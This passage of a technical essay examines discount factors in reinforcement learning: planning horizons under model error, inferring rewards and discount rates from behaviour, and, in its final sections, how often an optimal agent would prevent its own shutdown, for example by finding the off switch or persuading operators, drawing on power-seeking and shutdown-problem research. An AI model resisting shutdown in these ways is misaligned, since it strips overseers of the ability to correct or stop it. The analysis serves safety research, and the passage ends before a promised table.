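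A state can have a higher average return than another and still be worse for most reward functions, even when neither state is on the way to the other. The earlier two-way and three-way states have equal POWER at γ = 2/3, but 53 per cent of reward functions give a higher future return from the two-way state. Its return is usually above its average, which is pulled down by the occasional very low return when both terminal states are bad. The share of reward functions that give a higher return from the three-way state is 1/3 + γ/12 + 11γ²/60, which passes one half only at γ ≈ 0.75. Between γ = 0.67 and γ = 0.75, the three-way state therefore has more POWER but is worse for most reward functions.

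The second corridor cell, at the centre of the nine-cell maze, has the highest POWER for a far-sighted agent. An agent that starts at the far end of the corridor with γ near 1 passes through or stops at that cell for 5/9 of reward functions, because five of the nine possible destinations are there or beyond. However, it settles there for only 1/9, the same share as for any dead end.

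## Planning with an inaccurate model of the environment

So far we have mostly varied the reward function in a fixed environment. We can also keep the reward function fixed and ask which policies would be optimal if the same actions led to different states. This matters in practice because an agent often has to plan with a model estimated from limited data.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study an agent that estimates the transition probabilities, plans as if the estimates were exact, and then acts in the real environment. They distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the problem and determines how much future rewards actually count, from the planning discount factor, which is a setting of the planning algorithm and can be lower. If the model were perfect, the only reason to lower the planning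 discount factor would be to save computation, but when the model is estimated, lowering it can also lead to a better policy.

### How many policies could be optimal

Let Π(γ) be the set of policies that are optimal at γ for at least one transition function, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. Rewards here can depend on both state and action. Jiang and colleagues prove three properties of Π(γ).

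1. At γ = 0 it contains exactly one policy, the greedy one, provided that each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
2. As γ rises, the set never loses a policy.
3. For some γ below 1 it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided that the best immediate reward is not the same in every state.

The first claim holds because an agent with γ = 0 ignores where its actions lead.

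For the second, suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5 in some environment. We can slow this environment down by making every action leave the agent where it is with probability 8/9 and otherwise work as before. At γ = 0.9, the wait before each move discounts later rewards by an average factor of 0.5. Every policy's return is five times what it was in the original environment at γ = 0.5, so the same policy is optimal. A similar slowdown keeps the policy optimal for any increase in γ.

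The third claim uses a good state, which offers the highest reward anywhere, and a poor state, whose highest reward is lower. The policy for the remaining states can be any policy. The actions it picks lead to the good state, and all other actions lead to the poor one. The agent can stay in either state by taking the highest-reward action there. If the good state gives 0.1 more per step than the poor one and the policy never gives up more than 1 in immediate reward, the policy is optimal once the effective horizon exceeds 11 steps.

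Jiang and colleagues describe |A|^(|S|−2) as almost all policies, but with two actions it is only a quarter of them, although this number is a lower bound. Suppose the two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.8 in state X, and 0.6 and 0 in state Y.

| Policy | Lowest γ at which it can be optimal | An environment that makes it optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Higher reward in both states | 0 | any, if γ is low enough |
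| Lower reward at X only | 0.5 | the lower-reward action at X stays there; all others lead to Y |
| Lower reward at Y only | 0.6 | the policy's actions lead to X; the others lead to Y |
| Lower reward in both states | 0.75 | the policy's actions lead to X; the others lead to Y |

All four policies are possible from γ = 0.75 upwards.

This growth depends on attaching rewards to actions. If rewards depend only on the state, as in most of the earlier cases, and at least two states have different rewards, then every policy is uniquely optimal under some transition function at every γ between 0 and 1. This happens when the policy's actions lead to the state with the highest reward and all other actions lead to the state with the lowest.

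The set of possibilities also stays the same if we fix the transitions and vary the state rewards. A result by Turner and colleagues implies that, in a deterministic environment, the trajectories that are uniquely optimal for some reward function are the same at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Given the optimal state values at one discount factor, we can give each state a new reward equal to its value minus the new γ times the value of the best next state. The states then have the same optimal values at the new γ, so the same moves are optimal.

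In the earlier three-state example, with rewards of 0.6, 0.2 and 1, leaving A is optimal at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.2. This method gives new rewards of 0.88, 0.9 and 1 (after rescaling), which make leaving A optimal at γ = 0.2. Changing γ therefore changes the share of goals that favour each trajectory, but not which trajectories can be optimal for some goal.

### The bound on planning loss

The planning loss is the return that the agent gives up by following its planned policy instead of the truly optimal one. Jiang and colleagues measure it in the real environment, at the evaluation discount factor, from the starting state where it is largest. Let H be the effective horizon used in planning and H_eval the one used in evaluation. Suppose that rewards are known and lie between 0 and R, and that the agent has n samples of each action in each state. Then, with probability at least 1−δ:

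loss ≤ (H_eval − H)·R + 2H²·R·√( ln(2|S||A||Π(γ)|/δ) / 2n )

The first term is the loss from planning with too short a horizon, and it is zero when the two horizons are equal. The second is the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with H. Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n samples is likely to fall from the true mean. The inequality has to hold for every policy in Π(γ) at once, because the more policies there are, the more likely it is that one of them looks much better in the model than it really is.

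If we ignore slow changes in the logarithm, the bound is lowest at a horizon proportional to √n, so doubling that horizon takes four times as much data. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.99 for evaluation and δ = 0.01, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about 9 steps when n is 10,000. At that horizon it only guarantees a loss below 96R, and no policy could lose more than 100R anyway. The bound is therefore more useful for showing that more data favors a longer horizon than for choosing γ.

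The number of policies also affects the second term less than the argument implies. In this example, increasing the number of policies from one to 1,024 raises the term by about 36 per cent, while increasing the horizon from 1 to 100 multiplies it by 10,000 through the H² factor.

### Experiments in random environments

Jiang and colleagues' theorem does not show whether the number of possible policies rises gradually or jumps as the discount factor increases. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this number for ten states and two actions. They fixed a reward function and drew random transition functions until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. They repeated this at discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and the count rose gradually. Their approximate formula, 11e^γ − 10, gives 1 policy at γ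 = 0, about 8 at 0.5 and about 20 at 0.99.

These counts are far below the 256 policies that the theorem guarantees for γ close enough to 1. One reason is that random transition functions rarely resemble those constructed in the proof. Another is that Arumugam and colleagues ran their planning algorithm for only ten iterations, so it planned only ten steps ahead even at γ = 0.99.

To measure planning loss, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of the same size, with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. The agent estimated both rewards and transitions from 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions each. Loss was usually lowest at an intermediate planning discount factor, and this best value rose with the amount of data. Even with 50 trajectories, it averaged no more than about 0.65, which gives a horizon of roughly three steps, compared with 100 at the evaluation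 discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment.

A similar effect appears when the agent has an accurate simulator but too little time to plan with it. Jiang and colleagues varied how far ahead the planner searched in RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. An intermediate search depth gave the most reward, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated trajectories from 5,000 to 100,000.

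Other ways of restricting the policies also help. Arumugam and colleagues trained a neural network to land a simulated spacecraft, using a learned model of the physics. Performance in the learned model kept improving as the network grew, but performance in the actual simulator declined beyond about 250 hidden units. This supports the explanation that planners exploit errors in their models, because the comparison did not involve the discount factor.

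### A shorter horizon as a change to the model

Lowering γ has the same effect on the optimal policy as adding random jumps to the model. Suppose that at each step, whatever the agent does, it jumps with probability ε to a state chosen uniformly at random. The jumps add the same amount to the value of every action, so they don't affect the choice between actions. The optimal policy is therefore the same as in the original model with a discount factor of γ(1−ε).

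*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the matching value of ε as (γ − γ′)/γ, where γ′ is the lower discount factor. Planning at 0.5 instead of 0.99 is therefore equivalent to assuming a 49.5 per cent chance of a random jump at every step. (This also gives another proof that Π(γ) never loses a policy as γ rises.)

Normally, the more data an agent has about an action, the less it should rely on prior assumptions. But lowering γ is equivalent to mixing the same proportion of random jumps into every transition estimate, however much data supports it. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) points out that this amounts to a stronger prior for the state-action pairs with more data. A single planning discount factor can therefore make the agent rely too little on well-supported estimates and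 too much on poorly supported ones.

Amit et al. (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show a related equivalence. For several algorithms that learn values directly from experience, using a lower discount factor is the same as adding an explicit penalty term to the quantity the algorithm minimises. How well lowering the discount factor works depends strongly on the size and distribution of the data.

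### Longer horizons with experience

An agent can plan further ahead as its model improves, and learning from related environments can improve the model. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, gave an agent a sequence of 15 tasks with the same rewards but slightly different transitions. For each task, the agent had only five samples of each action in each state, which it combined with averages from earlier tasks. The best discount factor for planning rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7 over the 15 tasks. When the tasks had little in common, the best discount factor stayed near 0.5.

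More recent systems with learned models also do best at intermediate horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) reports the best results on four simulated control tasks when planning 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the standard setting of 6.

Poor performance on distant goals can come from the planner's objective rather than its model. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planner whose success rate fell from 94 to 26 per cent when the goal was 100 steps away instead of 25. With the same model and a learned measure of how long the goal would take to reach, the planner succeeded 98 per cent of the time at both distances.

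In some environments, planning with a short horizon reduces the value of the resulting policy only slightly, even when the model is perfect. Jiang, Singh and Tewari relate this loss to properties of the rewards and transitions in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. For example, a myopic agent loses nothing if actions have no effect on the next state.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend this analysis to agents that cannot see exactly which state they are in. They generated 10,000 random ten-state environments and merged the states into one to eight groups, so that the agent could see only its current group. The Blackwell threshold tended to be lower when there were fewer groups. With a single group, the agent can only pick the action with the highest average reward, which is the same at every γ.

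Another experiment used agents trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the highest discount factor tested (0.98) worked best. With moderate sensor noise, lower values could do better, and with heavy noise no value worked. The random-environment result applies to agents that act only on their latest observation. An agent with a memory could often work out where it is, and might then benefit from a longer horizon.

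### Predicting an agent in an uncertain environment

A longer horizon can increase the number of policies that might be optimal and also make more goals favour the same first action. The first is a count over possible environments for one goal, while the second is a share of goals in one environment. (Even in a known environment, goals can agree more on first actions while agreeing less on whole trajectories.)

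Both effects appear in the following case. An agent can enter either a terminal state S or a room with ten doors, each leading to a different terminal state. Opening the first door carries no penalty, opening the second carries a penalty of 0.1, and so on up to 0.9 for the tenth.

Suppose first that an observer knows where every door leads but not the agent's goal. If the rewards of S, the room and the ten terminal states are independent and uniform, entering the room is optimal for half of reward functions when γ is near 0 and for 10/11 of them when γ is near 1. The observer can therefore predict a far-sighted agent's first action better than a myopic agent's.

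Now suppose the observer knows the goal but not where the doors lead. S gives a reward of 0.4 per step, the room gives 0.9, one of the ten terminal states gives 1 per step and the other nine give 0. The agent knows which door leads to the reward of 1, but to the observer all ten are equally likely. Entering the room is optimal at every γ, wherever the doors lead. Once inside, the agent takes the right door only if its penalty is less than γ/(1−γ), and otherwise takes the door with no penalty.

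| γ | Doors the agent might choose | Chance that the observer's best guess is right | Chance that the agent reaches the reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 7 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 100% |

An observer who is unsure of the environment may therefore predict a far-sighted agent's exact policy less accurately than a myopic agent's, but in this case can predict the far-sighted agent's destination more accurately. The myopic agent always takes the free door, wherever it leads, while the far-sighted agent takes whichever door leads to the reward of 1.

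An agent's next action may also be hard to predict from its distant goal when there are several good routes. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, prove that, if behaviour depends only on the current state, a state reached later never carries more information about the present action than one reached sooner. In one of their examples, a robot must move three objects, in any of up to six orders. Every order produces the same final arrangement, so one can't infer from it which object the robot moved first.

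How hard an agent's policy is to predict depends on how likely the observer considers each environment, as well as on the number of possible policies. A far-sighted agent can therefore be easier to predict than a myopic one. Suppose the observer knows that the left of two doors eventually leads to a much better terminal state, but doesn't know which door opens onto the more rewarding room. The observer can predict that a sufficiently far-sighted agent will go left, but can only guess which door a myopic agent will choose.

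## Inferring goals when the discount factor is unknown

An observer often sees only an agent's behaviour and wants to infer the reward function behind it. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with a branch of economics that uses almost the same mathematics.

Past behaviour may be enough to predict an agent in an unchanged environment, but predicting it in a new one requires some knowledge of its goal. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Past data contained little evidence about the effect of a tax cut, so economists estimated car owners' preferences and calculated how they would respond to one.

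The more reward functions make a behaviour optimal, the less an observer learns from seeing it. Suppose the possible actions have optimality probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Seeing action 1 leaves a share p₁ of reward functions possible. Since the agent takes each action with its optimality probability, the average share left is p₁² + p₂² + …. This average is also the chance that two randomly drawn reward functions make the same action optimal.

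In the earlier example where leaving A leads to a choice between C and D, a higher γ raises this quantity for first actions and lowers it for whole trajectories. An observer therefore learns less from a far-sighted agent's first move than from a myopic agent's, but more from its whole trajectory. In the eleven-square grid, seeing a far-sighted agent avoid the shutdown square rules out 1/11 of reward functions, while seeing where it settles rules out 10/11.

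### A patient and an impatient agent that behave alike

These shares assume that the observer knows γ. An observer who doesn't know it can explain the same choice with different combinations of goal and discount factor. In the earlier choice between receiving x per step immediately and 1 per step after k steps without reward, the agent waits when γᵏ exceeds x. When k = 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 and x = 0.6 therefore waits, and so does an agent with γ = 0.5 and x = 0.3.

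| Worthless steps | Patient agent: 0.9ᵏ against 0.6 | Impatient agent: 0.5ᵏ against 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, waits | 0.50, waits |
| 2 | 0.81, waits | 0.25, takes early reward |
| 4 | 0.66, waits | 0.06, takes early reward |
| 5 | 0.59, takes early reward | 0.03, takes early reward |

With one unrewarded step before the later reward, both agents wait, so the observer cannot tell them apart. With two, the impatient agent takes the early reward, but the patient agent doesn't switch to it until there are five.

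Testing more delays does not always distinguish the two agents. If the impatient agent's early reward were 0.04, it too would wait through four worthless steps but not five, because 0.04 is between 0.5⁵ (about 0.03) and 0.5⁴ (about 0.06). The two agents would then make the same choice at every delay, even though one is more patient and has a better early option.

### Recovering rewards from two discount factors

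*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows when behaviour at two discount factors is enough to recover the reward function. The agents it studies receive a bonus for choosing unpredictably, so they take every action sometimes and better actions more often. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking that action and then continuing optimally, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that agents have small random preferences hidden from the observer.

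This randomness helps the observer. A perfectly optimal agent reveals only which action is best, but the frequencies of a random agent's actions also reveal by how much. They still reveal only differences between actions in the same state. With n states and k actions, a reward function contains nk numbers and the policy supplies n(k−1) of them, so n remain unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that for any list of state values v, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy π:

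r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. If v is 0 everywhere, only λ log π(a|s) is left, which doesn't contain γ. So if rewards can depend on the action, each such policy has a reward function that makes it optimal at every discount factor, and seeing one policy can't rule out any value of γ. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to fix the reward of one action in each state. This assumption supplies the n missing numbers.

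Observing a second discount factor can supply them from evidence instead. In the earlier three-state example, rewards depend only on the state, and the agent's only choice is whether to stay at A or leave for B and then C. For agents of this random kind, how often they stay depends on the rewards only through the number

D(γ) = r(A) − (1−γ)·r(B) − γ·r(C),

so an observer who knows γ and λ can calculate D from the frequency.

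| Rewards at A, B and C | D at γ = 0.9 | D at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 1 | −0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.68, 1, 1 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Agents with these two reward functions leave A equally often at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.2, if λ is small, one usually stays and the other usually leaves. An observer who measures −0.32 and 0.24 can solve for the rewards. The two measurements differ by 0.56, which is 0.7 times r(C) − r(B), so r(C) is 0.8 higher than r(B). Substituting this back shows that r(A) is 0.4 higher than r(B). The only remaining unknown is a constant added to all three rewards, which doesn't affect behaviour.

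Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general, provided that no other change to the rewards would leave behaviour the same at both discount factors. The condition fails in the three-state example if rewards can depend on the action, because there are then three unknown differences between rewards and the observer has only two frequencies. The condition is more likely to hold when every state offers several actions with varied effects. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for agents that differ only in their discount factors.

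Small measurement errors can also change the estimated rewards substantially when the discount factors are close. With γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.91, an error of 0.01 in one value of D changes the estimate of r(C) − r(B) by 1. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the observer knows both policies exactly. It also assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities, λ and both discount factors, and that the two agents have the same reward function.

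*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) covers agents that share a reward function but have unknown discount factors. In its test environments, only the true discount factors could explain all the agents' behaviour. But in a toy environment with two agents, every pair of discount factors could explain the behaviour when combined with some reward function. About 40 per cent of these reward functions gave large errors on new tasks.

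### Assuming the wrong discount factor

An observer who assumes too low a discount factor can mistake a means for an end. Suppose the patient agent passes through a worthless state to reach the late reward. An observer who thinks the agent is myopic will infer that the worthless state is more rewarding than the early option. If someone then blocks the path from that state to the late reward, the observer will wrongly predict that the agent still goes to the worthless state. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a myopic agent.

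Assuming too high a discount factor causes the opposite mistake. An agent with γ = 0.5 prefers a reward of 0.6 per step starting immediately to a reward of 1 per step starting after one step with no reward. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 will infer from this choice that the early per-step reward is at least 99 per cent as large as the late one.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that an observer can be sure of inferring a reward function with the right optimal policies only if the assumed discount factor is exactly correct. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a tiny error can have a large effect. Skalse and Abate had left this question open in 2022, though they expected a nearly correct value to do little harm.

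In an example adapted from the 2024 paper, an agent can go to its destination directly or take a detour through a middle state. Two reward functions are identical except that the second gives 900 more for entering the middle state and 1,000 less for leaving it. At γ = 0.9, the detour's return changes by 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so an observer who assumes this value cannot tell the two reward functions apart. At γ = 0.89, the change is 900 − 890 = 10. If the first function's rewards are all between 0 and 1, this increase always makes the detour optimal under the second.

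Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs score close to 0.5. Skalse and Abate show that, in any environment where actions make a difference, any error in the discount factor γ, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward function differs from the true one by less than 0.5. Published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so in practice the error may not be small.

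This worst case requires rewards far larger than the differences in return that determine the agent's choice. If every reward in the example is between −1 and 1, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the detour's return by at most 0.01, which affects the choice only when the two routes have almost equal returns. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, but the restricted set must still include the true one.

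In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate give one such restriction. They argue that if only one transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. As in the earlier case of a single rewarded state, this holds for a positive reward in a deterministic environment but can fail when transitions are random.

### Agents that do not discount exponentially

The discounting used so far is called exponential, but behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In its simplest form, hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+t). Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate the difference with a gym membership in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

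The agent divides a reward t steps away by t + 1. It can go home for a reward of 0 or buy a membership for −1. After buying, it can go home for 0, or exercise for −16 and then receive 30. Before buying, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Only exponential discounting never causes such reversals.

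What the agent does depends on how it deals with its changing preferences:

- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve agent makes a new plan at each step and does not expect to change its mind. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent predicts that it would not exercise, so it goes home without buying.

All three agents have the same rewards and the same discount function. To an observer who assumes exponential discounting and knows that going home is always worth 0, the naïve agent's behaviour makes sense only if buying a membership has no cost.

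Even an observer who knows an agent's type and discount function may be unable to infer how a time-consistent agent with the same goal would act. Skalse and Abate prove this for agents whose choices are slightly random, in almost any environment that always ends within a fixed number of steps. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ, unless γ equals the weight that the observed agent gives to a reward one step away.

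For the gym agent, that weight is 1/2, so the result covers every discount factor except 0.5. At γ = 0.5, the two kinds of discounting first differ for rewards two steps away, with weights of 1/3 and 1/4. A second theorem shows that the same ambiguity still arises in some environments at this discount factor.

### Estimating the discount factor

An observer who already knows the rewards can estimate γ from behaviour instead. *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, gives an algorithm that takes the agent's action in every state and finds the discount factors at which this policy is optimal.

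1. List every policy that differs from the observed one in a single state.
2. For each of these, solve a polynomial equation to find the discount factors at which it and the observed policy have equal value.
3. Keep the points where the observed policy is optimal. Then test one discount factor between each neighbouring pair of points, and one above the highest, to see which intervals belong to the answer.

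The first step relies on a 1966 result by Richard Smallwood, which implies that the optimal policy changes in one state at a time as γ rises. (If several states change at the same γ, we can treat them as changing one after another.) With 10 states and 3 actions, the algorithm therefore compares the observed policy with only the 20 policies that differ from it in one state, instead of all 59,048 others. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues prove that it finds every interval in which the policy is optimal. If it can locate the crossing points only to within δ, it loses at most δ at each end of an interval, as long as the points are more than 2δ apart.

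The discount factors consistent with an agent's behaviour may form separate intervals. In the earlier example with actions a₁, a₂ and a₃, an agent that takes a₁ could have a discount factor below 1/4 or above 1/2. The range of possible discount factors widens if the agent is only approximately optimal. When the early reward is 0.6 and there is one worthless step, an optimal agent that takes the early reward must have γ ≤ 0.6. If its return could be up to 10 per cent below the optimum, γ could be as high as 0.67.

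Observing the same agent in several environments narrows the range of possible discount factors. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated agents with γ = 0.9 while the rewards and transitions changed over 20 stages, and kept only the discount factors consistent with every policy. With 10 or 100 states, the remaining values were all 0.90 to two decimal places. They ranged from 0.87 to 0.90 with 20 states and from 0.87 to 0.91 with 50.

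The observer in these simulations sees whole policies but does not choose the environments. An observer who can choose them needs to see only one action in each. With one worthless step, the agent waits if γ exceeds x, so its choice at x = 0.5 shows which half of the range contains γ. Setting x to the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range with each choice, and ten choices reduce it to less than 0.001. For a very patient agent, each decision to wait doubles the lower bound on its effective horizon.

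This method needs a known x, but the observer can measure x first by offering a choice without a delay. Suppose the agent can choose between the early reward and a gamble that leads immediately to the large reward with probability p and otherwise to a worthless terminal state. Either reward would start immediately, so γ cancels out and the agent gambles when p exceeds x. At p = 0.5, the patient agent with x = 0.6 refuses the gamble and the impatient agent with x = 0.04 accepts it, although they made the same choice at every delay. The observer can therefore measure x by varying p, and then measure γ by varying the delay or the early reward. Both measurements require that the agent maximises its expected discounted reward and doesn't change its choices to mislead the observer.

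## An agent that can delay its own shutdown

An observer who knows an agent's discount factor can estimate how much effort the agent would put into staying switched on. Suppose an agent can either shut down at once or enter a corridor of preventive steps, such as finding the off switch or persuading an operator not to use it. Shutdown is a terminal state, and the corridor leads to ten other terminal states, each representing a way of carrying on. All rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, including the reward for shutdown, which represents how much the agent values the world that goes on without it.

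With k preventive steps, the rescaled return from prevention is a weighted average. The rewards of the steps, which average 1/2, have a total weight of 1−γᵏ, and the best of the ten terminal states, which averages 10/11, has a weight of γᵏ. Because the reward for shutdown is uniform, prevention is optimal for a share of goals equal to the mean of this return, (1−γᵏ)/2 + (10/11)γᵏ, or 1/2 + (9/22)γᵏ.

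| Preventive steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 64.3% | 87.0% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 74.8% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| 500 | 50.0% | 50.3% | 74.8% | 88.9% |

The share of goals for which preventing shutdown is optimal depends almost entirely on how long prevention takes compared with the effective horizon. When it takes half the horizon, such as 50 steps at γ = 0.99 or 500 steps at γ = 0.999, prevention is optimal for about 75 per cent of goals. When it takes several horizons, the share is close to 50 per cent.

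At γ = 0.9, preventing shutdown and accepting it are each optimal for half of goals, because the ten later options hardly count and the early preventive steps have the same average reward as shutdown. Lowering γ therefore removes the tendency to prevent shutdown without creating a tendency to accept it. As in the grid world, a myopic agent with two alternatives to shutdown instead of one still avoids shutdown for two thirds of goals.

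A short horizon gives more protection if the agent must give up reward to prevent shutdown. Suppose that every preventive step earns a reward of 0 and the other rewards are still random. Prevention is then optimal for a fraction (10/11)γᵏ of goals. With k = 50 steps, that is 0.5 per cent at γ = 0.9, 55 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 86 per cent at γ = 0.999.

How often an agent prevents shutdown also depends on whether it can give up partway. Suppose that the preventive steps again have random rewards, but the agent can enter shutdown from any of them and cannot leave it afterwards. An agent with γ near 0 continues only while the next step has a higher reward than shutdown. It takes the first step for half of goals, but it completes all 50 only if shutdown has the lowest of the 51 rewards, which happens for about 2 per cent of goals. A far-sighted agent with the same options still prevents shutdown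 for about 10/11 of goals.

### Whether random goals are a guide to real ones

These percentages are shares of randomly drawn goals, and philosophers disagree about how much such shares can predict. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2025) also gives agents random desires and finds that rational choice favours options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or offer more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list and concludes that the results support predictions of catastrophe only weakly.

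The tendency to leave less to chance can even favour shutdown. Suppose shutdown has a certain result, while each of two alternatives leads immediately to one of two terminal states with equal probability. The value of each alternative is then an average of two random rewards, which is less likely to be very high than a single reward. Shutdown is therefore optimal for 38 per cent of goals, compared with 33 per cent if all three results were certain. This holds at every discount factor between 0 and 1 because the agent makes no later choice.

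Tarsney expects better predictions for very powerful agents, which in the corridor example would have many more than ten options. Increasing the number of options from ten to 1,000 raises the limiting share from 91 to 99.9 per cent, but with 50 preventive steps and γ = 0.99, the share rises only from 75 to 80 per cent. Increasing γ to 0.999 has a larger effect, raising the share for ten options from 75 to 89 per cent. Tarsney's model has no discounting, so its agents behave like fully patient ones, and agents that discount will show weaker tendencies.

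Training could also make some goals much more likely than others. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Krakovna and Kramar, considers an agent that has learned some reward function consistent with good performance in training. The agent then reaches a new state, where it can shut down or move to other states it has never visited. One of these is recurrent, meaning some policy can always return to it. If γ is high enough, the earlier argument, which swaps shutdown's reward with another state's, applies to the recurrent state. If all reward functions consistent with training are equally likely, adding more recurrent states makes shutdown less and less likely.

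Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because modern systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. Similarly, a model might learn from other requests that it should honour a shutdown request. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem would still hold, but the swapped reward functions might be much less likely than the originals. Thorstad accepts that training might include too few shutdown requests for this to work reliably, but the number of permutations does not determine whether it does.

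### Agents that do not optimise

The counts also assume that the agent chooses optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this assumption with the retargetability condition mentioned earlier. The condition covers agents that accept any outcome above a threshold, agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, and even agents that always choose the worst outcome. If an agent of this last kind can settle in shutdown or in any of ten other states, it also usually avoids shutdown, because shutdown is the worst of the eleven for only 1/11 of goals.

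This result holds only if the agent takes distant outcomes into account. A planner that looks only ten steps ahead doesn't consider the terminal states beyond a 50-step corridor. It compares shutdown with one fixed sequence of preventive steps, and neither choice offers more options than the other. Turner and Tadepalli make a related point about *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which most of the items lie beyond the first room. The argument that an agent will leave the room for most goals applies only if its learning algorithm explores well enough to reach those items.

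Randomness in the agent's choices also weakens its tendency to prevent shutdown. Suppose the agent in the first table chooses between shutdown and prevention with probabilities proportional to exp(score/λ), as in the previous section, with scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 1. Averaged over goals, it prevents shutdown about 60 per cent of the time near γ = 1, compared with 91 per cent for an optimal agent. With 50 preventive steps and γ = 0.99, it does so about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for an optimal agent.

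### How much a patient agent will give up

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that "patience trades off against shutdownability" without assuming that the agent's goal is drawn at random. The more patient an agent is, the more it is willing to give up to control whether someone presses its shutdown button. The theorem is about an agent that has already finished training, so patience here is part of the agent's own preferences.

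Thornley assumes that a number, called utility, represents how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. The theorem has five premises:

- **Patience.** In the case at hand, the agent would give up some utility e at an early step for a larger gain at a later step. It would also refuse an extra e at the early step if this meant a large enough loss at the later one.
- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
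- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Option set independence.** The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- **Pareto indifference.** The agent is indifferent between two trajectories that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.

We can prove the theorem by comparing an ordinary trajectory with one that is identical until the button ends it just before the later step. By completeness, the agent either likes the ordinary trajectory at least as much as the shortened one or prefers the shortened one.

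1. If it likes the ordinary trajectory at least as much, patience gives a third trajectory that it likes even more, in which it gives up e early and gains more later. By transitivity, it prefers this to the shortened trajectory. It would therefore give up e to prevent shutdown and get the larger later reward.
2. If it prefers the shortened trajectory, patience gives a trajectory that it likes even less than the ordinary one, in which it gets an extra e early and loses more later. By transitivity, it would give up that extra e to bring about shutdown.

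In Thornley's example, an agent's utility at each step is the number of facts it discovers. A useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If it also places no value on shutdown itself, it will give up the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101.

Suppose an agent discounts exponentially, discovers one fact per step while it stays on, and gets no value from being shut down. The table shows the largest number of facts it would sacrifice now to prevent a permanent shutdown.

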